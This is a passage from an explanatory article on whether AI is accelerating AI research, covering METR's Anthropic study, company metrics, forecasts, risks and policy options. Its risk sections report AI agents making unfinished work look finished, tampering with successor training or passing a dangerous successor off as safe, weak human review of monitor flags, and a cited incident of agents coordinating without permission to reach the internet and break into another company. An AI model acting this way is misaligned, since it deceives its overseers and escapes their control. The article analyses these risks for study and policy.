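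dprkay redrew METR's graph with the help of Claude Opus 5.5, and the new version suggests both a large jump with Mythos and faster growth afterward, with scores rising 1.63 times as fast as before. dprkay also notes that two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones, and infers that each pair is two versions of the same underlying model. If so, the unreleased models add less independent evidence than two separately trained models would. These are reasonable objections to the exact figure, but there is still an acceleration to explain.

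AI progress can accelerate without AI doing the research. Epoch AI had earlier examented four measures of AI progress and found that three sped up around the time developers introduced reasoning models, while the fourth showed no acceleration. Reasoning models improved about two to three times as fast as other models. Developers had started using more reinforcement learning and letting models reason for longer. Those changes could have sped up progress even if people had done all the research.

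### How much of the increase is due to AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's training computing power kept growing, but METR says this growth didn't speed up when progress did. METR guesses that AI now accounts for about 80 per cent of the increase in pace, though it calls this estimate substantially uncertain. It thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

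The 80 per cent applies to the increase in pace, not to all of Anthropic's progress. If the old pace is 1 and the new one is 2, AI contributes 0.8 of the increase. Without AI the pace would be 1.2, so on these figures AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast.

The interviews suggest how AI could speed up research. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speedup. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speedup was due to AI.

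Some critics think computing power explains more than METR allows. They objected that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing even faster than its models' abilities, and that the public evidence lacked rigour, largely because of the redactions. Dean Ball, a policy writer who works at OpenAI, discusses these objections in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, where the sceptics include David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, both speaking for themselves.

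METR's finding about training partly answers the point about spending. But Ball adds that AI companies use enormous amounts of computing power to run models that write code, design experiments and produce training data. If Anthropic runs ten times as many agents as before, AI is doing more of the research, but the extra help comes from using more hardware. This matters for a software intelligence explosion, which has to continue without extra hardware. METR saw figures on Anthropic's spending on agents over time, so it may have accounted for the added hardware.

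### What Anthropic kept private

METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say where a redaction affected its conclusions, but readers have to rely on METR's judgement more than it would like. Not everyone on METR's team agreed that progress had doubled.

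The evidence on bottlenecks is among the hardest to check. METR saw no limit on algorithms, data or computing power that would prevent further progress over the next year, but it isn't confident about this because its understanding changed several times as it received more information. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of various bottlenecks.

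Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis. His reason is plausible, but the public still can't test the 80 per cent estimate or find out whether a bottleneck is close.

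METR also compared Anthropic's August 2026 risk report with a private version. In the public version, Anthropic said AI made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast as without AI. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had lowered its confidence in this judgement because some of its tests had become too easy to show further improvement. Privately, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup of just below 2x. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but called a true figure above 2x plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97x from one of the company's private indicators.

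METR concluded that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

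METR had also criticised an earlier risk report, from February 2026. It agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this. Anthropic had surveyed a few staff about how they used the model and had counted missing answers as negative. The risk report also left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

In November, as it prepared to sell shares to the public, Anthropic wrote in its amended offering document that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Ajeya Cotra explains the definition's two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress must be at least twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI automation of research must be a plausible cause. Cotra, who works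 at METR but didn't work on the study or see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold.

That may well be right, but METR's figure doesn't establish it. METR compared the current pace with the average between March 2024 and October 2025, while Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow in METR's baseline period, the policy's baseline is higher than METR's.

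### What companies say about themselves

Anthropic has published several measurements of its own. They all point in the same direction, but they measure different things, and outsiders haven't audited them.

| Anthropic's measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2021 to 2024 | 1 | 8 (second quarter of 2026) |
| Success on its hardest, least-specified coding tasks | 26 per cent (six months earlier) | 76 per cent (May 2026) |
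| Speed of training code after a model improves it, compared with the original | about 3 times (May 2025) | about 52 times (April 2026) |
| Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | under 1 per cent (February 2026) | 26 per cent (August 2026) |

The amount of code is the easiest of these to count but may be a poor measure of research progress. Anthropic admits that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. METR (2026) calculated the effect on research output if the new code were as good and as concise as the old. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and the rest of the job got no faster, output would rise by the square root of 8, or about 2.8-fold, under a standard economic model. The gain is smaller if much of the extra code is unnecessary.

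In the training-code test, each new model tries to make the same code run faster. The table shows the results, as reported by Tom's Hardware. This work is useful to an AI developer, and the test provides the kind of reliable feedback that helps improvement loops work. But a 52-fold speedup on one piece of code doesn't make a laboratory 52 times as fast, because the rest of the work takes as long as before.

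In a September 2026 post, Anthropic reported the share of research work that Claude "leads". People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much Claude had contributed. The company would learn more if people rated a sample of the same projects without seeing the models' ratings. The percentage also measures how the work gets done rather than how much the results improve, so a project that Claude led badly would still raise it.

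In September 2026, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. This claim describes what the system can do, not how much it speeds up research. People direct the system and still set the company's research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

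### Twelve times as productive?

Anthropic employees give much larger estimates of how much AI speeds up their own work. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast in October, about twice what they had reported a few months earlier. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence because people gave them little thought and individual gains don't translate directly into company-wide progress.

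Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had already questioned an earlier, smaller claim of a fourfold productivity gain. For that claim to be true, Anthropic would have to find AI as useful as having all its technical staff work four times as fast, including in meetings and while thinking. The post described this as very unlikely.

Cotra thinks a gain of about tenfold is now plausible. She starts from the fact that capability depends on both computing power and better algorithms. If computing power kept growing at the same rate while overall progress doubled, algorithms had to improve more than twice as fast. For example, if each source used to contribute half of the old pace, the contribution from algorithms had to triple, from 0.5 to 1.5 times that pace. If algorithms used to contribute two-thirds, it had to rise 2.5-fold. Because it is unclear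 how much of the speedup AI caused, she uses a range of 2 to 3.

Researchers also need experiments to find better algorithms. Cotra assumes that their labour and the computing power for experiments matter equally, so labour has to become *x*² times as productive for algorithms to improve *x* times as fast. That means labour has to become 4 to 9 times as productive. She then raises the estimate to about 10 times, because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner.

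This is close to the employees' figure of 12, but the agreement may be a coincidence. The result depends heavily on how much labour matters relative to experiments. Cotra assumes an exponent of 0.5 for labour, so a 2.5-fold improvement in algorithms requires labour to become 6.25 times as productive. If labour mattered more than experiments, with an exponent of 0.7, a 3.7-fold gain would be enough. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain.

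A controlled trial would be better evidence than a poll, but trials have become hard to run. METR has been measuring how quickly programmers finish tasks when they are allowed to use AI and when they aren't. In February, METR (2026) reported that some programmers were leaving out tasks they couldn't bear to do without AI. One compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. AI probably helps most with the tasks people leave out, so such a trial is likely to underestimate its benefits.

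### Helping to build a successor, or building one?

Ball distinguishes two ways a technology can contribute to its own improvement. In weak recursion, as with iron and railways, the technology helps people make more or better versions of it. In strong recursion, it plans and carries out the development of its successor by itself. He thinks there is ample evidence of weak recursion at AI companies and almost none of strong recursion.

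METR's main result fits the weak kind. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly sped up research by assisting them, although they saw early signs that it was doing more by itself in some parts of model training. Ball suspects that human researchers usually specify the "well-specified tasks", following goals that managers have set. McCandlish likewise says METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training without help.

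The other company figures mostly belong in the same category. Writing more code and speeding up a training program are inputs to the next model, and OpenAI's research intern works under human direction by definition. The work that Claude "leads" comes closest to the strong kind, but people supervise it, and leading a quarter of the projects falls short of deciding what the next model should be and carrying out the whole plan.

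Ball's distinction is useful for judging how much control people have, but it is little help in judging speed. He thinks weak recursion could bring faster progress over the next year than anyone has seen so far, and a laboratory could pass Sunehag's test even if people made every important decision. Ball's job gives him a reason to defend the use of AI in AI research, though he says the views are his own and that handing over control would be a bad idea.

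### Research without a clear answer

The evidence is much weaker for open-ended research, where people have to decide which questions are worth asking and when an answer is good enough. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both resulting studies. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome.

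Two cases are too few to show how often agents fail at research, and the original researchers may have preferred their own approach to the problem. Anthropic has also trained more capable models since then. But good engineering with a poor result is what one would expect if AI had become very useful for weak recursion without being ready for strong recursion.

Work that passes a test may not be good enough to use. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding about SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming problems from real projects. The projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written solutions that passed the benchmark's tests. AECI relies mainly on tasks with checkable answers, so progress on it could also look more useful than it is.

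### Forecasts after the METR study

After reading METR's study, several forecasters moved up their predictions for when AI research will be automated. The AI Futures Project, a research group, had described very rapid automation of AI research in a scenario called *AI 2027*. One of its forecasters, Eli Lifland, moved his median date for a "superhuman AI researcher", a system that can take over AI research, from about 2030 to 2027. All the group's forecasters now think such a system will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

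They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. The METR study was the biggest reason for the change. If METR's central estimates are right, the acceleration caused by AI is five months ahead of the group's scenario.

In thezvi, Mowshowitz thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, but he would be surprised if nothing close to that existed by the end of 2028. He also reports that Paul Christiano, who in 2018 expected gradual but possibly very fast progress, now thinks very rapid progress is likely soon. Cotra says that if the present acceleration compounds, a "naive" extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

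Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's data and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. This forecast depends heavily on the choice of curve. A straight line through the two published figures, under 1 per cent in February and 26 per cent in August, would not reach 100 per cent until early 2028. Progress could also slow near the end, since the last tasks to be automated are likely to be the hardest.

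Forecasters who expected slower progress had made their predictions before the study. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR used a simple model to predict that AI would do 99 per cent of AI research and development in about 2032. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts about artificial general intelligence, which it defined as AI that outperforms a top professional in every mainly non-physical job. Their median date was 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. Meeting that definition is much harder than automating AI research, so both dates could be right.

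The recent record favours forecasts of faster progress. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project had given the acceleration that occurred about a 4 per cent chance. But most of the November revisions rely on METR's study, so they don't independently confirm one another. If the real increase is closer to 1.3 than to 2, many of those revisions will have been too large.

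### What would show that the loop sustains itself?

A doubled pace doesn't show that improvement has become self-sustaining. Anthropic could have moved from 15 points a year to 29 because AI gave its researchers a single large boost, or because the company ran more agents. To find out whether improvement is self-sustaining, observers would need to see what happens to the pace when computing power and human labour stop growing, or subtract the effects of their growth.

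If good ideas keep getting harder to find, progress can stay at 29 points a year only if successive AI models make researchers more and more productive. If the acceleration were self-sustaining, the yearly gain would keep rising, perhaps from 29 points to 40 and then 55. A return to 15 points, with no sign that the benchmarks had become too easy, would suggest that the boost had worn off. Researchers developed models of feedback strength earlier in 2026 that predict which of these should happen, but they need better data to test them.

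AI companies could provide much of that data without revealing their methods. They could publish how much computing power they use for training, experiments and running research agents, and how many people work on research. They could also compare how well each new model and its predecessor improve AI when given equal budgets. If each generation needed less work than the last, and the gains held up in full-sized training runs, that would be direct evidence of Sunehag's positive recursive gain.

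Outsiders can look for evidence of a speedup that doesn't depend on a company's own index. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs that language models had sped up discovery. These records cover work that nobody designed as a test for AI. But they will be late to show an acceleration if companies use their best models privately for months and keep the most valuable discoveries to themselves.

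## Why would a fast rise in machine ability be dangerous?

A more capable AI system can do more harm if someone misuses it or if it pursues the wrong goal. A fast rise in ability adds to the danger because governments, hospitals and safety researchers don't automatically speed up too. The table uses METR's figures for Anthropic to show how many index points models would gain over example periods at the company's old pace of about 15 points a year, its recent pace of 29, and ten times the old pace, which nobody has observed.

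| Period | 15 a year | 29 a year | 150 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months for a government to write a rule | 22.5 | 43.5 | 225 |
| Six months between new models | 7.5 | 14.5 | 75 |
| Four months between a leader and its rival | 5 | 9.7 | 50 |

On Epoch AI's similar index, 16 points separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Claude Opus 4.8.

### Less time to respond

Suppose safety researchers notice that models have started hiding their mistakes, and need a year to develop a reliable test for this. At the old pace, the test is ready when models are a year more advanced than the ones the researchers studied. At ten times that pace, models have made ten years' worth of progress by then, and the test may not work on them.

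A fast rise in machine ability could be dangerous even without an intelligence explosion. If the pace doubles, people have half as long to respond to each gain, which is a danger unless they respond faster too. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) expect the speed of response to vary by field. AI can find a weakness in a program and help fix it, so defence might keep pace with attack. AI could also help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient.

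### Flaws that pass to successors

Suppose an AI agent has learned to make unfinished work look finished. Its developer then uses it to choose training data and write tests for the next model. The tests reward work that looks finished, so the next model learns the same habit, hides it better, and then helps to train another.

An agent with a hidden aim could do this deliberately, by tampering with its successor's training or making a dangerous successor look safe in tests. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) calls the process a "misalignment cycle", where "misalignment" means that an AI system pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

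This can continue only if people miss the flaw in each generation. According to Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, a safety organisation, Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and people review about 50. Standard tests also recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones researchers had trained to be misaligned.

The full cycle is still a prediction, but three of the models that agents trained in RSI Arena were less safe than the original.

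Pistillo and colleagues stress that the danger could arise without an intelligence explosion, even at today's pace, if agents did enough of the work with little supervision. Faster progress would leave people less time to find a flaw before it passed to the next model.

### Bigger jumps between models

Suppose a new model can break into a small clinic's computers. A criminal uses it, the clinic loses a week of work, and hospitals elsewhere fix the same weakness. Six months later, when a new model could have broken into a large hospital's computers, the hospital is better defended. If the developer had gone straight to a model that could attack hundreds of hospitals at once, the hospitals would have had no smaller attack to learn from.

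Ord lists the loss of such lessons among the dangers of recursive self-improvement. These lessons matter because people often don't foresee how models will fail. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) says that leading models have shown several new safety failures in the past two years, and he isn't sure anyone clearly anticipated them. In one, reasoning models talked themselves out of following their safety training.

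The size of a jump between models depends on the pace of progress and the time between models. A company that doubles its pace can keep the jumps the same size by releasing models twice as often, but people then have half as long to learn from each one. A modest speed-up therefore weakens this protection, and a very large one could remove it. Secrecy can also weaken or remove it at any pace, because companies use their best models internally first and outsiders may never see the intermediate ones.

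### When a short lead becomes decisive

If progress became ten times as fast, a rival four months behind the leader would be missing more than three years' worth of progress at today's pace. A state with that advantage might find weaknesses in another state's military networks faster than that state could fix them. If the weaker state saw this coming, it might attack first.

Chan and colleagues also worry that AI could make it easier for a leader to seize power illegally within a country. Such a leader needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they can refuse. If AI systems did their jobs, fewer people could stop him.

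A decisive lead depends on an intelligence explosion more than the other dangers do. If progress only doubled in speed, a four-month lead would equal eight months of progress at the old pace, which probably wouldn't let one state overpower another. Rivals can also catch up by copying methods or hiring the leader's staff, and Chan and colleagues accept that the spread of technology could help preserve the balance of power.

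### The warning from 22 researchers

Chan and colleagues' paper has 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. According to Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, they wrote in a personal capacity. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, dated 28 September 2026, is a summary of this paper, not a separate study.

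"Language, Thinking about Thinking, and the Intelligence Explosion" claims that AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years, which could compress years of progress into months or less. Such rapid progress could bring new medicines sooner, but people could also lose control of AI systems, which in the most extreme case could lead to human extinction. As evidence that containment can already fail, the paper cites an incident in which many of about 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated without permission, reached the internet and broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

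One estimate of how many AI researchers a company could run is based on how much text its computers can produce. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on attempts lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the daily total by the tokens used per attempt gives 20 million researchers, with a possible tenfold error either way. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems will need no more computing power to run than today's systems.

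To calculate how quickly progress would speed up, they average estimates from three areas of AI research, which gives 1.40 for λ (how well parallel effort adds up) and 1.01 for β (how fast ideas get harder to find). With these values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. Progress would then be more than ten times as fast as today, and what now takes a year would take about five weeks.

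The value of λ looks too high because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, even though the paper says extra researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ were 0.6 and the ratio of λ to β stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about three years.

Chan and colleagues present their evidence as preliminary. Their calculation leaves out shortages of data and computing power, and they say growth in computing power may have inflated the estimates it uses. They have no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow the process. Like Cunningham and colleagues, they think the feedback is still too weak for an intelligence explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close.

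### What could governments do?

Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare before these questions are settled, because a fast acceleration would leave no time to pass laws. They suggest requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does, how quickly algorithms improve, and how they divide spending among people, experiments and AI researchers. Ord would have companies report the generation time too. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, governments' recent transparency rules don't focus on signs of automated AI research.

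Reporting also has broad support among researchers. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions (2026)* describes interviews with 25 of them. They disagreed about whether regulators should set "red lines" that AI development must not cross, but almost all favoured more transparency.

Chan and colleagues also suggest placing independent auditors or supervisors inside AI companies, and compare this with how the United States supervises nuclear plants and banks. Supervisors could see models the public can't, and might notice a flaw before it reached a successor model.

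Governments could also limit how much machine ability may rise in a given period, or prepare ways to pause particular research jobs in data centres. A limit would address the dangers of short response times and large jumps most directly, but it would need a reliable measure of ability. When estimates are as far apart as METR's for Anthropic, a company and its regulator could disagree about whether the company had exceeded the limit. The paper also warns that a government could abuse these powers, for example by slowing every company except one it favoured.

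### Should either side start?

Even a company that fears recursive self-improvement might start it because a rival will. Some people at a safety workshop in October 2026 described this as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. Conitzer, who attended, used a simple game to find out when that description is accurate.

Companies A and B each decide whether to start. A company that starts gains a benefit of 1. Let *d* be the expected damage that one company's process does to each company. If the damage from two processes adds up, A receives 1 − 2*d* when both start, 1 − *d* when only A starts, −*d* when only B starts, and 0 when neither does. The table shows A's payoffs, and B's are the same with the roles reversed.

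| Expected damage | Both start | Only A starts | Only B starts | Neither starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4, adds up | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| 3/4, adds up | −1/2 | 1/4 | −3/4 | 0 |
| 3/2, adds up | −2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 |
| 3/2, doesn't add up | −1/2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 |

When the damage adds up, starting changes A's payoff by 1 − *d*, whatever B does. If *d* is 1/4, both companies start and both benefit. If *d* is 3/4, both still start, but each ends up with −1/2, when each would have had 0 if neither had started. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, and it occurs only when *d* is between 1/2 and 1. If *d* is 3/2, even a company that cares only about itself does better by not starting.

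The damage from two processes might not add up. For example, if recursive self-improvement either always destroys humanity or never does, two processes would be no more dangerous than one. If *d* is 3/2, A should then hold back if B does, but start if B starts, since A will suffer the damage anyway and can at least get the benefit. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt.

Conitzer compares the race between AI companies to two tenants who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one tenant lights candles, the other gains nothing by sitting in the dark. They could both refrain, but he thinks the most likely reason they wouldn't is habit. They had always burned tiny candles safely, and they kept lighting candles when only large ones were available. He suggests that AI companies may likewise be continuing a race that began with less dangerous systems.

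The two games need different solutions. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each company gains by breaking a promise to hold back, so an agreement needs penalties. In the candle game, each wants to hold back if it can be sure the other will, so a way to check on each other might be enough. But this assumes the companies agree about the danger. If B thinks *d* is only 1/4, it will start whatever A does. A, which thinks *d* is 3/2, would then do best to start too.

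Conitzer's numbers are illustrations, and he doubts anyone knows enough to estimate the real ones. At the workshop, his group listed conditions to meet before starting recursive self-improvement. Their suggestions ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to making sure AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes. He thinks the suggestions varied so widely because some people imagined a stronger version of today's AI, while others imagined machines that control factories or act for reasons people can't understand. He concludes that nobody can claim the process is safe while its risks are so poorly understood.

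### The case against broad restrictions

In Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball argues against banning the use of AI to improve AI, because he thinks a ban would make AI safety much harder, and perhaps impossible, to achieve. Every leading company's safety plan relies on AI to watch other agents, strengthen computer security and help researchers understand models. Some of this research also makes models more capable, so a law could not easily ban capabilities research while allowing safety research.

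He also expects more capable AI to transform medicine. If it would bring a cure five years sooner, stopping its development could lead to the deaths of people who fall ill in those five years. AI that finds weaknesses in software can help criminals, but those weaknesses already existed, and hostile governments may already know about them.

These objections are strong against a total ban but weaker against a speed limit, which would leave today's AI available for safety work and medicine. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a limit would still delay some benefits. The delay to new treatments would depend partly on whether the bottleneck was AI or clinical trials.

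Ball supports laws that keep people in control of AI development. He would require the largest companies to accept outside evaluators, disclose worrying incidents and undergo safety audits. Chan and colleagues propose similar measures, so the two sides share some common ground even though they disagree about a ban.

Requiring a person's signature is not enough to keep people in control. In 2024, an international group of scientists proposed that no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and help. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development (2025)* notes that it is still unclear what would make such approval meaningful. Conitzer gives the example of a judge deciding whether to grant bail after a computer has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple program, engineers may find it even harder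 to overrule an AI system that understands its proposed successor better than they do. A regulator could test this by planting known flaws in some proposals and checking how often the engineers reject those proposals.
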